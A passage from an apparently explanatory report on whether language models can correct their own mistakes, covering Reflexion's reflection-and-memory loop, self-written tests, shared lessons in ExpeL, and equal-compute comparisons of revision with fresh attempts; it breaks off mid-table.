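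Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and concluded that producing good feedback is the bottleneck, since models can usually improve an answer once they have it. They identified three conditions under which revision works, any one of which can be enough:

- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, for instance, it can check each name separately.
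- Reliable external feedback is available, such as the result of running code.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, often with more than 100,000 examples.

For general tasks that met none of these conditions, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone. They rejected some apparent successes because the experimenters had used oracle labels, and others, including Self-Refine, because the first prompt was weak.

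They argue that a fair test starts from the best first answer the model can give with the same resources. If a system uses a search engine only when revising, for example, the improvement may come from the search rather than the revision, because the model could have searched before answering. Feedback from running code raises this problem less, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a draft.

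The SAT results fit the first condition well. Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH by having two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy each of its 23 tasks is to check. Tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (where 1 would be a perfect match in order). There were clear exceptions. Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues, had the largest gain at 16.2 points but a checking score of only 36 out of 100. The task with the highest checking score, completing sequences of brackets, gained 3.1 points. Tasks that need more reasoning also seemed to gain more, with a correlation of 0.54. On film recommendations, which scored low on both counts, revision lowered the models' scores by 4.3 points on average.

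The gains on Humanity's Last Exam fit the survey least well, because answers to expert questions are usually hard to check. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both improved by more than chance would explain, but they started from very low scores and used three calls, while the baseline used one.

Zhang's study is the broadest test, covering 29 open-weight models on up to three benchmarks each. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. In many other cases it helped, sometimes by a lot. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, as revision corrected 381 answers and made 44 correct ones wrong.

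However, a first score of 17.4% on grade-school maths is suspiciously low. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.7% on its first answers in Zhang's experiment and 83.6% in the one by Liu and colleagues, who asked for reasoning. Zhang's setup probably left many models too little room to work, so revision repaired some of the damage. This is the weak-first-answer problem that Kamoi and colleagues described. Reasoning models were affected too. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used up its 1,024 reasoning tokens before finishing its first attempt on 650 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. Such models may gain less from being asked again if they have enough tokens to finish their first attempt. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that DeepSeek-R1 and similar models benefited little from them, and that plain chain of thought was competitive with the methods while using less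 computation.

Since revision helps some answers and harms others, Zhang also tried to predict which ones to revise. A small classifier used signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to ask for a second. On BoolQ, revising everything cut Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, selective revision did worse than revising everything, with Qwen3-Coder-30B scoring 56.1% and 83.7% respectively. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it is unclear from the records whether the classifiers were always tested on questions they had not been tuned on. Such a classifier also learns from labelled examples, so a system that uses one does not rely on the model's judgement alone.

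## How does Reflexion work?

A model that relies only on its own judgement to revise an answer cannot reliably detect its errors. Reflexion uses an evaluator to judge each attempt. In the main experiments, the evaluator relied on a household simulator and a hand-written rule, on an answer key, or on tests that the model wrote itself.

### The parts and the loop

Shinn and colleagues built Reflexion from three roles and a memory. The same language model can fill all three roles.

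- The actor used ReAct in the household and question-answering experiments. ReAct is a 2022 prompting method in which the model alternates short written thoughts with actions, such as opening a drawer or searching Wikipedia.
- The evaluator gives only a pass or a fail. Shinn and colleagues threw away any finer score so that the method would work wherever someone can tell success from failure.
- The reflection step is a further call to the model, which reads the failed attempt, the verdict and any earlier notes before it writes a new one. The prompt for this step includes two examples of a failed attempt followed by a note.
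- The memory holds the notes, while the record of each attempt disappears when the attempt ends.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of code:

```python
notes = []
for trial in range(max_trials):
    attempt = actor(task, notes[-limit:])
    passed = evaluator(attempt)
    if passed:
        break
    notes.append(reflect(task, attempt, passed, notes[-limit:]))
```

Reflexion kept at most three notes in the prompt for household tasks and one for programming. With a limit of three, the prompt for the fifth attempt contains only the notes from attempts two, three and four.

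Reflexion's household agent starts each attempt from scratch, whereas Self-Refine edits a draft. The simulator puts every object back in its place, and the agent's notes are all it has from earlier attempts. For factual questions, the code that Shinn and colleagues released has four settings for what carries over to the next attempt: nothing, the previous attempt's reasoning, the note, or both.

One attempt at a household task can take 30 actions, each with its own model call, while the reflection adds only one more call. Most of the cost comes from the retries, since 12 full attempts take well over 300 calls.

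### Reinforcement in words

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, another name for its parameters. Shinn and colleagues call their method verbal reinforcement learning because a failure changes only the text that the model reads. They treat the actor model $M_a$ and its memory together as the policy, meaning whatever determines the next action. If $r_t$ is the reflection on attempt *t* and Ω is the limit on notes, then

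$$\text{policy}_t = (M_a, \text{mem}_t), \qquad \text{mem}_{t+1} = \text{the last } \Omega \text{ notes in } (\text{mem}_t, r_t).$$

$M_a$ has no subscript *t* because it never changes.

Because Reflexion stores lessons as text instead of changing the model's weights, it works with models available only through an online service, and people can read what the agent has "learned". When an attempt of 30 actions fails, the failure signal alone doesn't identify which action was the mistake, so the model tries to work that out in its reflection.

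Reflexion's drawback is that it does not carry lessons from one task to another. An agent in one simulated room never sees notes about another, and the code released by Shinn and colleagues discards its programming notes after each problem. The agent gets better at retrying a task it has just failed, which is narrower than what people usually mean by learning from experience. Developers still use the design. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with the same loop and a memory of at most three notes.

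### The mug and the desk lamp

In one published run, the agent is in a simulated bedroom with two desks, a bed, shelves and drawers. Its task is to examine a mug with the desk lamp, which means picking up the mug and switching on the lamp beside it. The first attempt goes like this:

1. The agent checks some drawers, then goes to desk 1, where it sees both a mug and a desk lamp.
2. It picks up the mug and writes that it now has to find a lamp, although there is one in front of it.
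3. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens".
4. It goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and writes that it has found the lamp.
5. It tries twice to use the lamp. Nothing happens either time, and the attempt ends in failure.

In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that next time it would go to desk 1, where the lamp was. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. Without notes, the agent needed six attempts at the same task.

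The useful part of the note was the lamp's location. The note's diagnosis, that the agent searched in the wrong order, is doubtful because the agent failed by losing track of where the lamp was. On the second attempt, it again took the mug before using the lamp, and it succeeded.

The model may also have copied the wording of its note about the mug. One of the two examples in the reflection prompt involves a bowl in a room with the same furniture, and the lamp is on desk 1 there too. The note about the mug repeats that example's note almost word for word, including the sentence about desk 1. The model may have taken the lamp's location from its own record or copied it from an example that happened to match. The diagnosis doesn't fit the bowl example either, since the agent there had found the lamp before the bowl.

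### Household tasks

On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, the simulator reported when the agent had reached the goal. A hand-written rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. The rule needs no answer key, but a robot in a real house would need another way to tell when it had finished.

The agent solved 63% of the tasks at the first attempt. In the logs that *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reanalysed, 50 of the 134 tasks needed at least one reflection. After 12 attempts the agent had solved 130 tasks, or 97%. A comparison agent that could retry under the same rule but wrote no notes levelled off at 75%.

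This is Reflexion's most convincing result. The gap is about 30 tasks, far too many to explain by chance, and the baseline agent could also retry tasks. However, each run stopped once a further attempt solved nothing new, so the agent without notes may have had fewer attempts. The agent with notes left four tasks unsolved, and in each it ended up repeating an action that did nothing. Notes can also keep an agent stuck, because it may store a false account of the task and repeatedly act on it, as Dixit and colleagues found.

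### Factual questions

For HotpotQA, the agent could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase within an article and submit an answer. The evaluator accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the answer key, so these scores depend on oracle labels.

On the first attempt at 100 questions, the Reflexion agent answered 32% correctly and the agent without notes 34%. Over seven attempts, the agent without notes never corrected a wrong answer. Shinn and colleagues give Reflexion's final score as 51% in one place and 54% in another. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain in a replication with GPT-3.5, from 32% to 44% after five attempts.

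In one of the published successes, the agent again misdiagnosed its mistake. The question was which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the television film *Grown-Ups* is best known for. The agent first looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who was not in the film, and wrongly answered with the name of his character. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have searched for Gorden Kaye, which it had already done. On the second attempt, instead of following this note, it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film, and got the right answer. The verdict "incorrect" probably helped more than the note did.

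That verdict helps most when there are few possible answers. For another question, the agent had to say which of two musicians had been in more bands. After learning that its first choice was wrong, it counted seven bands for each musician and then switched to the other, which was correct.

Shinn and colleagues also tried to separate the value of the reflection from the value of seeing the previous attempt. They gave the model the relevant Wikipedia text, so that it only had to reason. Showing it the record of its last attempt helped, and adding a reflection raised the score by a further eight points, or eight more correct answers on 100 questions.

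### Programs and self-written tests

For programming, the model writes the tests that judge its own work:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a set of tests, each with an explanation in words.
2. Software removes any test that is not valid code and keeps up to six.
3. The model writes a program, and the computer runs it on those tests.
4. If a test fails, the model reads the result, writes a reflection and then writes a new program.
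5. The loop ends when every test passes or the attempts run out. The benchmark's own hidden tests then score the final program.

The table shows the results with GPT-4. A false pass is an incorrect program that passes the model's tests, and a false fail is a correct program that fails them.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Passing programs that were wrong | Failing programs that were right |
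|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | not given | not given |

The HumanEval result, about 18 more problems solved out of 164, made Reflexion well known. Ozer and colleagues came close to it, going from 81.7% to 89.4%. On LeetCode Hard, a set of 40 difficult contest-style problems that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, the score doubled from three problems to six, which could easily be chance.

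Kadam (2026) notes in *Beyond Passing Tests* that HumanEval and MBPP are saturated. Because such benchmarks can no longer separate strong models, the rise from 80% to 91% is now mainly of historical interest. The way the tests went wrong is more likely to carry over to newer systems.

### Why MBPP got worse

Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's loss on MBPP in Python to false passes. When a wrong program passes the model's tests, the loop stops and the model submits it. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with only 1.4% on HumanEval.

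False passes can't fully explain the drop in score. A false pass on the first attempt leaves a wrong program in place, but that program would have been wrong without Reflexion too, so the false pass prevents an improvement but doesn't lower the score. MBPP in Rust also had a false-pass rate of 16%, and its score went up.

The false fails account for the rest. Let *s* be the share of first programs that pass the model's tests, *f* the share of passing programs that are wrong, and *g* the share of failing programs that are right. The accuracy before any revision is then

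$$a_0 = s(1-f) + (1-s)g.$$

If the published rates describe the first programs, we can solve this equation for *s* and then calculate the share of programs in each group. On MBPP in Python, 0.801 = 0.837*s* + 0.59(1 − *s*), so *s* is about 0.85. The table shows each group as a percentage of all programs.

| | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Python | MBPP, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but passed, so never revised | 1 | 14 | 10 |
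| Wrong and failed, so revision could fix them | 19 | 6 | 19 |
| Right but failed, so revision could spoil them | 13 | 9 | 20 |
| Change in score (points) | +10.9 | −3.0 | +4.5 |

On MBPP in Python, there were more correct programs that the loop could break than wrong ones it could fix. The reverse was true on HumanEval. In Rust the two groups were about the same size and the score still rose, so GPT-4 must often have kept or restored a correct program when one of its tests was faulty.

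A false fail is easy to produce. One HumanEval problem asks for the digits of a number shifted to the right, or reversed if the shift is larger than the number of digits, so 12345 with a shift of 6 should give 54321. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model's own test expects 51234. A correct program fails that test, and the model then has to work out whether the program or the test is wrong.

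A false pass is more likely when the model misreads the problem, because it can build the same misreading into both the program and the tests. MBPP's very short problem descriptions probably make such misreadings more common.

### Do newer models write better tests?

A single wrong test is enough to send a correct program back for repair. Chen, Tao and colleagues had four models from 2024 write ten tests per problem. On HumanEval, 89.8% of GPT-4o's tests had the right expected output, but all ten were right for only 59.1% of problems, compared with 56.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

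The repairs then lowered scores on easier problems. After two rounds of repair using the details of each failed test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, fell from 89.0% to 79.3%. On medium-difficulty contest problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 33.1% to 40.0% after two rounds in which the only feedback was that its program had failed. This difference fits the accounting above. On easy contest problems, 57% of GPT-4o's programs were correct but failed its own tests, and 9% were wrong and failed. On medium ones, the figures were 28% and 65%.

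Models from 2025 still make such mistakes. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that roughly 14% to 22% of the tests written by four of them, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, asserted behaviour that the model had made up. These are rates of faulty tests, not of faulty programs that slip through, so they can't be compared with the 16.3%. But test quality clearly matters to Reflexion. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (2024) ran an adapted version of Reflexion on a harder programming benchmark, using test suites that were between 60% and 100% valid, and the adapted version's score rose with the share of valid tests.

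There is also some dispute about whether the original experiment relied only on self-written tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues say that hidden tests triggered Reflexion's repairs, which would make the code results another case of oracle labels. The released code does run the hidden tests inside the loop. However, if they alone had determined when to revise, no correct program would have been changed, and the MBPP score should not have fallen unless GPT-4 did worse on that run. The drop suggests that the model's own tests helped determine when to revise.

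### Removing the tests or the reflection

Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 60% | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 68% | 34 |

Without tests, GPT-4 had to judge for itself whether its program was right. Shinn and colleagues report that it couldn't, and that it kept making harmful edits to programs it should have left alone. This is intrinsic self-correction, which has had similar results in maths and common-sense reasoning. Without reflection, the model saw which tests had failed and immediately rewrote the program, but the rewrites did not fix the errors the tests had caught.

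Taken at face value, the table suggests that both parts are necessary, but each step from 52% to 60% to 68% is only four problems. In the best case for Reflexion, it solved four problems that GPT-4 alone had missed and failed none that GPT-4 alone had solved. Even then, chance alone would make all four differences favor the same method one time in eight. The ablation fits the claim that writing a reflection helps beyond seeing the test results, but it is too small to establish it.

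### Where Reflexion failed

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts at each. Its score rose from 33% to 35%, compared with 33% to 34% for an agent that retried without reflections, and the reflections it wrote were not helpful.

The Reflexion paper first attributed the agent's poor results in the shop to the search engine, which can return poor matches even when the agent plans well. It also argues that Reflexion does badly on tasks that need a lot of varied exploration. In the household, the agent can see what it can open or pick up. In the shop, it has to think of a search phrase, and a note that the last phrase failed gives it little idea of which one would work.

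Reflexion did not help StarChat-beta, a small open model from 2023, which solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without it. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the ability to write useful corrections comes with stronger models.

The loop can also fail to start if a small model judges its own answers too leniently. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), Mirzaei had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluate its own answers to 300 maths questions. It judged every answer correct, so it never wrote a reflection, and Reflexion amounted to a single chain of thought per question.

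Shinn and colleagues describe further limits. The agent can settle on a poor strategy and keep refining it, because nothing guarantees that its notes will lead towards a solution. A memory of one to three notes soon loses earlier lessons, so they suggest a searchable database instead. Self-written tests also don't suit every program. A function that returns random values, calls an outside service or runs several processes at once may have no single correct output, so comparing its output with an expected value can't reliably show whether it works.

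## Do written reflections help later attempts?

An agent that wrote notes eventually solved 97% of Reflexion's household tasks, while one that only retried levelled off at 75%. That is good evidence that notes can help. But some of the published notes misdiagnosed the failure and the next attempt succeeded anyway, so a success after a note may have little to do with the note's content.

### The note or the extra attempt

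Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychology test made up of trick questions. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. In half of the sessions the models invented new questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Each session had three steps:

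1. The model produces four questions and three models mark them. One objection is enough to fail a question.
2. The model explains why the failed questions failed and turns this into advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions.
3. The model replaces the failed questions four separate times, once with each form of advice and once with no advice.

The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, because the questions that had passed were never replaced. If the replacements had simply passed at the same rate as the first questions, the result would have been

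$$0.230 + 0.770 \times 0.230 = 0.407,$$

so another try could account for about 18 of the 21 points. The same sum predicts 31.4% for the invented questions, where the models reached 28.1%, and 49.4% for the existing ones, where they reached 60.2%. It is a rough estimate, because a model that fails once may be less likely than average to pass the next time.

Retries with no advice did about as well as retries with keywords or step-by-step instructions. Explanations did better overall, but for six of the eight models their advantage over the alternatives was not clear. The five reasoning models gained about 22 points on average, as did the three others.

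Of the 567 replacements that failed, 484 (85%) failed for the same kind of reason as before. Randomly shuffling the failures would give about 75%, so the excess over chance is about 11 points. In one case, o4-mini reasoned that a well-known riddle about lily pads was not in the test, although it was, and submitted it. After the question failed, the model gave the same justification and submitted it again.

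Keeping the number of attempts the same isolates the effect of the notes more cleanly. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticise each one, and then read all the answers and critiques before giving a final answer. In the control condition, the model read only the four answers. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which the researchers marked by hand, accuracy was 80.8% without critiques and 76.2% with them. A single answer scored 80.3%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the critiques raised an automatic measure of answer quality from 60.7 to 72.8.

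Li and colleagues tested which HotpotQA questions the critiques helped by giving the model ten answers per question and varying how many were right. Critiques helped when the share of right answers was below about 50% for hard questions, 30% for medium ones and 20% for easy ones. Without critiques, the model mostly followed the majority. With them it did so less often, which helps when most of the answers are wrong and hurts when most are right.

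Someone with a real question doesn't know how many of the answers are right, so Li and colleagues suggest checking how much the answers agree. If they mostly agree, reflection is unlikely to help. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reprints this analysis, but the results still come from a 2023 model.

### Notes that repeat themselves

A note that says the same thing as the last one gives the agent nothing new to try. To measure this, Dixit and colleagues calculated a reflection repetition rate (RRR) for each task in Reflexion's household logs, which came from GPT-3.5:

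$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{notes that nearly copy an earlier note}}{\text{all notes} - 1}.$$

A note counts as a near-copy if a text-comparison program rates it at least 85% similar to an earlier one. If an agent writes five notes and two of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a task's memory frozen when the rate is 0.5 or higher.

Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, 16 had frozen memories. Those tasks took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the other 34. The rank correlation between repetition and the number of attempts was 0.81. Part of this correlation arises because an agent that succeeds after one or two notes has little chance to repeat itself. Hard tasks may also cause repetition, rather than repetition causing more attempts.

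None of the 121 notes for these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to find. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulator restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

### Wiping the memory

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5, allowing up to ten attempts per task and wiping the memory before each one. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, though these had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It failed the other 14 every time. The researchers conclude that the notes hurt performance on the two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond the model's abilities.

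The evidence for both conclusions is weak. An ordinary Reflexion agent also has no notes on its first attempt, so wiping the memory changes nothing at that point. The two successes show that GPT-3.5 could do these tasks, but not that removing the notes caused the success. Bad notes may have held it back in the original run.

The claim about the other 14 tasks depends on how many the agent had originally solved, and the study is inconsistent on this. Its text reports that ordinary Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. Its results table gives the same total, but also lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each task, with fewer than ten for 12 of them. The per-task counts are much more likely to be right. Reflexion's published run left only four of all 134 household tasks unsolved, so if these are the same logs, the agent must eventually have solved at least 12 of the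 16.

On that reading, the model had used its notes when it solved ten of the 14 tasks that were supposedly beyond it. At face value, it then did better with the notes on ten tasks and better with an empty memory on two.

A mismatch in task numbers between the old logs and the new runs could explain both this reversal and why the notes never mention the right objects. Dixit and colleagues took each object's name from the task's folder, not from the instructions recorded in the log, so their check would not have caught this mismatch. This is only a possibility, but the 0 in 121 figure should be checked against the logged instructions before anyone relies on it.

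A later model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes when it ran ordinary Reflexion on the 16 tasks. It still solved only two tasks, and its average repetition rate was 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the GPT-3.5 logs. In one task, the agent began copying the numbered plans from its notes into its commands, and the simulator could not interpret them.

### Does more detailed feedback give better notes?

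Dixit and colleagues attribute the bad notes to pass-or-fail feedback. It doesn't show which action caused the failure, so the model makes up a plausible explanation. A failed unit test is more informative because it identifies an input for which the program gave the wrong output.

The study's comparison across tasks fits this explanation. Memories froze in 55 of 67 tasks (82%) in the simulated shop and 16 of 50 (32%) in the household, both of which had pass-or-fail feedback, but in only 4 of 23 programming problems (17%), where the model saw test results. The gap between the household and programming amounts to only three or four programming problems, and shopping differs from programming in many ways besides feedback. The study also reports 46% for HotpotQA, but that is the share of questions the agent never answered correctly, so it doesn't measure repetition.

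Test results did not always prevent repetition either. On one HumanEval problem, the model wrote nine nearly identical notes about how its program updated the limits of a search, but never identified the input that made the program fail.

The proposed remedy is to copy the failures from the log. A short program finds every command that returned "Nothing happens" and every command the agent repeated, then adds them to the reflection prompt. For the mug task, the list would include the attempt to put the mug in the coffee machine and the simulator's response. The model then explains these failures and writes a new plan.

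With this change, 134 of 156 notes (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Naming the right object was easier because the prompt also included the task's instructions and told the model to name the exact objects. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one of them at the first attempt, before it had written any notes. It had failed only one of the three in every other rerun. On that task, it gave up a fixed idea of where the lamp was and found another lamp on its fourth attempt.

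With the same remedy, the model still solved two of the four frozen programming problems, gaining one and losing one. It solved the new one on its first attempt, before it had written any notes, so the notes can't explain that gain. The remedy clearly improved the notes on the household tasks, but only one household task provides evidence that better notes led to more solved tasks.

### Notes written during a single attempt

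The agent described in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* adapts Reflexion to a setting with no retries, since a real home, unlike a simulated one, can't undo every mistake. This agent writes its notes during a single attempt:

1. The agent takes an action, such as switching off a light, and reads the result.
2. A model checks the record so far for confused reasoning and repeated errors, and scores it 1 or 0.
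3. If the score is 0, the model writes a note, which the agent reads before its next action.

The published procedure multiplies each new score by all the earlier ones, so a single 0 makes every later score 0. From then on, the agent writes a note after every action, even if it has recovered.

On 250 requests involving several devices, Reflexion did worse than a plain model for five of the six models tested. Scores ranged from 0 to 100 and compared the agent's commands with the correct ones. GPT-5 mini scored 84.7 with Reflexion and 86.2 as a plain model. Gemma 2 27B fell from 34.3 to 28.8 with Reflexion, and only Grok improved, from 86.3 to 87.8. Most of these gaps are well within the margin of error. ReAct is a more relevant comparison because it is the same kind of agent without the written reflections. Adding the reflections changed scores by at most 1.1 points in either direction.

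The study also included 25 test cases on responding to failures such as power cuts. Reflexion scored higher than the model alone for three of the six models and lower for the other three, and each Reflexion score had a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points. The researchers see promise in agents for such tasks, but these results give little reason to add written reflections.

### Lessons shared across tasks

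Original Reflexion discards its notes when it moves to a new task. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, built an agent that learns general rules from practice and uses them on tasks it hasn't seen:

1. The agent attempts a set of practice tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails, and saves every attempt.
2. GPT-4 compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for patterns across successes on different tasks. It can add a rule to a shared list, edit one, or vote a rule up or down.
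3. On a new task, the agent gets one attempt. Its prompt contains all the rules and the most similar successful attempts from practice.

A new rule starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the rule is deleted when its count reaches zero. The prompt tells GPT-4 to upvote rules that are strongly relevant to the attempts it is reading and to downvote those that contradict or duplicate others, so the votes do not directly measure whether a rule works. A false rule can survive if it sounds relevant and no other rule conflicts with it.

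With GPT-3.5 as the agent, ExpeL raised the success rate on HotpotQA from 28% to 39%, about the same as Reflexion after three retries (40%). On household tasks, ExpeL raised it from 40% to 59%, compared with 54% for Reflexion. ExpeL did not retry the test tasks, so some of what the agent learned in practice carried over. For example, one rule was to consider an object's typical use when searching for it, and the agent then looked for a pan first on the stove instead of in the drawers.

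On the household tasks, however, the saved attempts helped more than the rules. ExpeL scored 55% with only the saved attempts and 50% with only the rules. On HotpotQA the rules helped more, scoring 36% against 31% for the saved attempts. When Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the agent's Reflexion notes while it wrote the rules, the HotpotQA score fell from 39% to 29%, almost the same as with no learning. They suspect that false statements in the notes made the rules worse.

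Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, reran both methods on three recent open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory fixed, so Reflexion's notes also had to carry over to new tasks. The table shows the percentage of household tasks solved, and the average over the nine pairings of a model with household, shopping or elementary science tasks.

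| Memory | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma 4 31B | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 40.6 |
| Reflexion | 46.7 | 87.3 | 98.0 | 52.9 |
| ExpeL | 7.2 | 88.0 | 96.7 | 45.0 |
| Records of past attempts | 41.6 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 53.5 |
| Stored lessons | 42.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 49.0 |
| Lessons written for one task, then discarded | 54.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 59.9 |

Reflexion beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations, though in one of them by only 0.3 points. ExpeL helped the two stronger models on household tasks, but cut Llama 4 Scout's score to a quarter of its score without memory. On average, agents did worse with stored lessons than with plain records of what had happened.

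### How one false lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues call their explanation "error reproduction". Suppose an agent stores the false rule that the lamp is always on the desk. In later tasks it looks for the lamp on the desk first, and its records include those searches. When the model next looks for patterns in its records, it may derive the same rule again. Deleting the original rule does not help, because the records still contain the searches it caused.

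In their alternative, the bottom row of the table, the agent writes a lesson from its records just before a task and throws it away afterwards. It can write a pattern to imitate, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid, or use the records as they are. It chooses based on how well each option has worked on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried. When the researchers made this system keep its lessons, Llama 4 Scout's household score fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, and Qwen's fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

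This is fairly direct evidence that keeping the lessons did harm, but the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. To find false rules, Wang and colleagues flagged any rule whose use coincided with a success rate at least five points lower. A sound rule could also be flagged if the agent used it on harder tasks, and they say the audit cannot establish cause. The size of their method's advantage also depends on its settings. Discounting old results slightly faster cut Qwen's household score from 96.0% to 87.3%, the same as Reflexion's.

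A mistake in memory can override an answer the model recognises as correct. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new maths question that mentioned Tuesday, the agent recognised that the right answer was 61 but still doubled it to 122. The researchers generated this explanation for analysis, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent that stored its own planned routes immediately did worse than a version that stored the correct routes.

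Agents can also overturn a false belief, but only if they happen to test it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, with files for keeping notes. One agent recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground, but later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock for building. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

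Cloos and colleagues also edited the files directly. Deleting a false belief improved an agent's later performance, while deleting the description of a useful technique worsened performance on the task that needed it. Deleting everything would therefore remove useful lessons along with false beliefs.

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes filtering lessons before they enter the memory by requiring evidence for each one. An agent recording that an online service is unreliable would have to cite, say, three specific failures. This makes baseless generalisations less likely and lets a person check the claim. It would not catch every false lesson, because three real failures could all come from the same temporary fault. If the agent then stops using the service, it will never get the successful results that would show the lesson is wrong.

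## Is revising better than trying again?

Extra attempts alone may explain some of Reflexion's successes. The same doubt applies to every refinement loop, because revision uses model calls that could have generated fresh answers to the same question. An equal-compute comparison gives revision and fresh attempts the same number of model calls or tokens and measures which solves more problems.

### What the same budget buys

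With *r* refinement rounds, Self-Refine makes 1 + 2*r* model calls, so two rounds take five calls. Its rewriting prompts get longer each round, so the total history the model rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Fresh attempts all start from the same short prompt and can run at the same time.

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. With *p* = 0.3 and five attempts,

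$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

A model that is right less than a third of the time can produce at least one right answer in five tries 83% of the time. Two rounds of refinement also take five calls.

That figure depends on two assumptions. One is that the attempts are independent, each with the same 30% chance of success. In practice, a model may succeed 60% of the time on half of the questions and never on the rest. It still averages 30%, but five attempts then include a success only 49% of the time. A first failure also makes it more likely that the question is a hard one, which in this example lowers the next attempt's chance of success from 30% to 17%.

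The other assumption is that there is a reliable way to pick the correct answer. A good set of tests can find the one correct program among five, but a majority vote often can't. If each answer has a probability of *p* = 0.3 of being correct on every question, a vote among five answers is right about 54% of the time when no two wrong answers match, and about 16% when the wrong answers are all the same.

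When a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3 and a test can identify a correct answer, two fresh attempts succeed 51% of the time. A refinement round that spends two calls on a wrong answer has to fix it more than 51% of the time to do better.

### Debate against voting

Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate in an equal-compute comparison. In this method, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 and the full GSM8K test set. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

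| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
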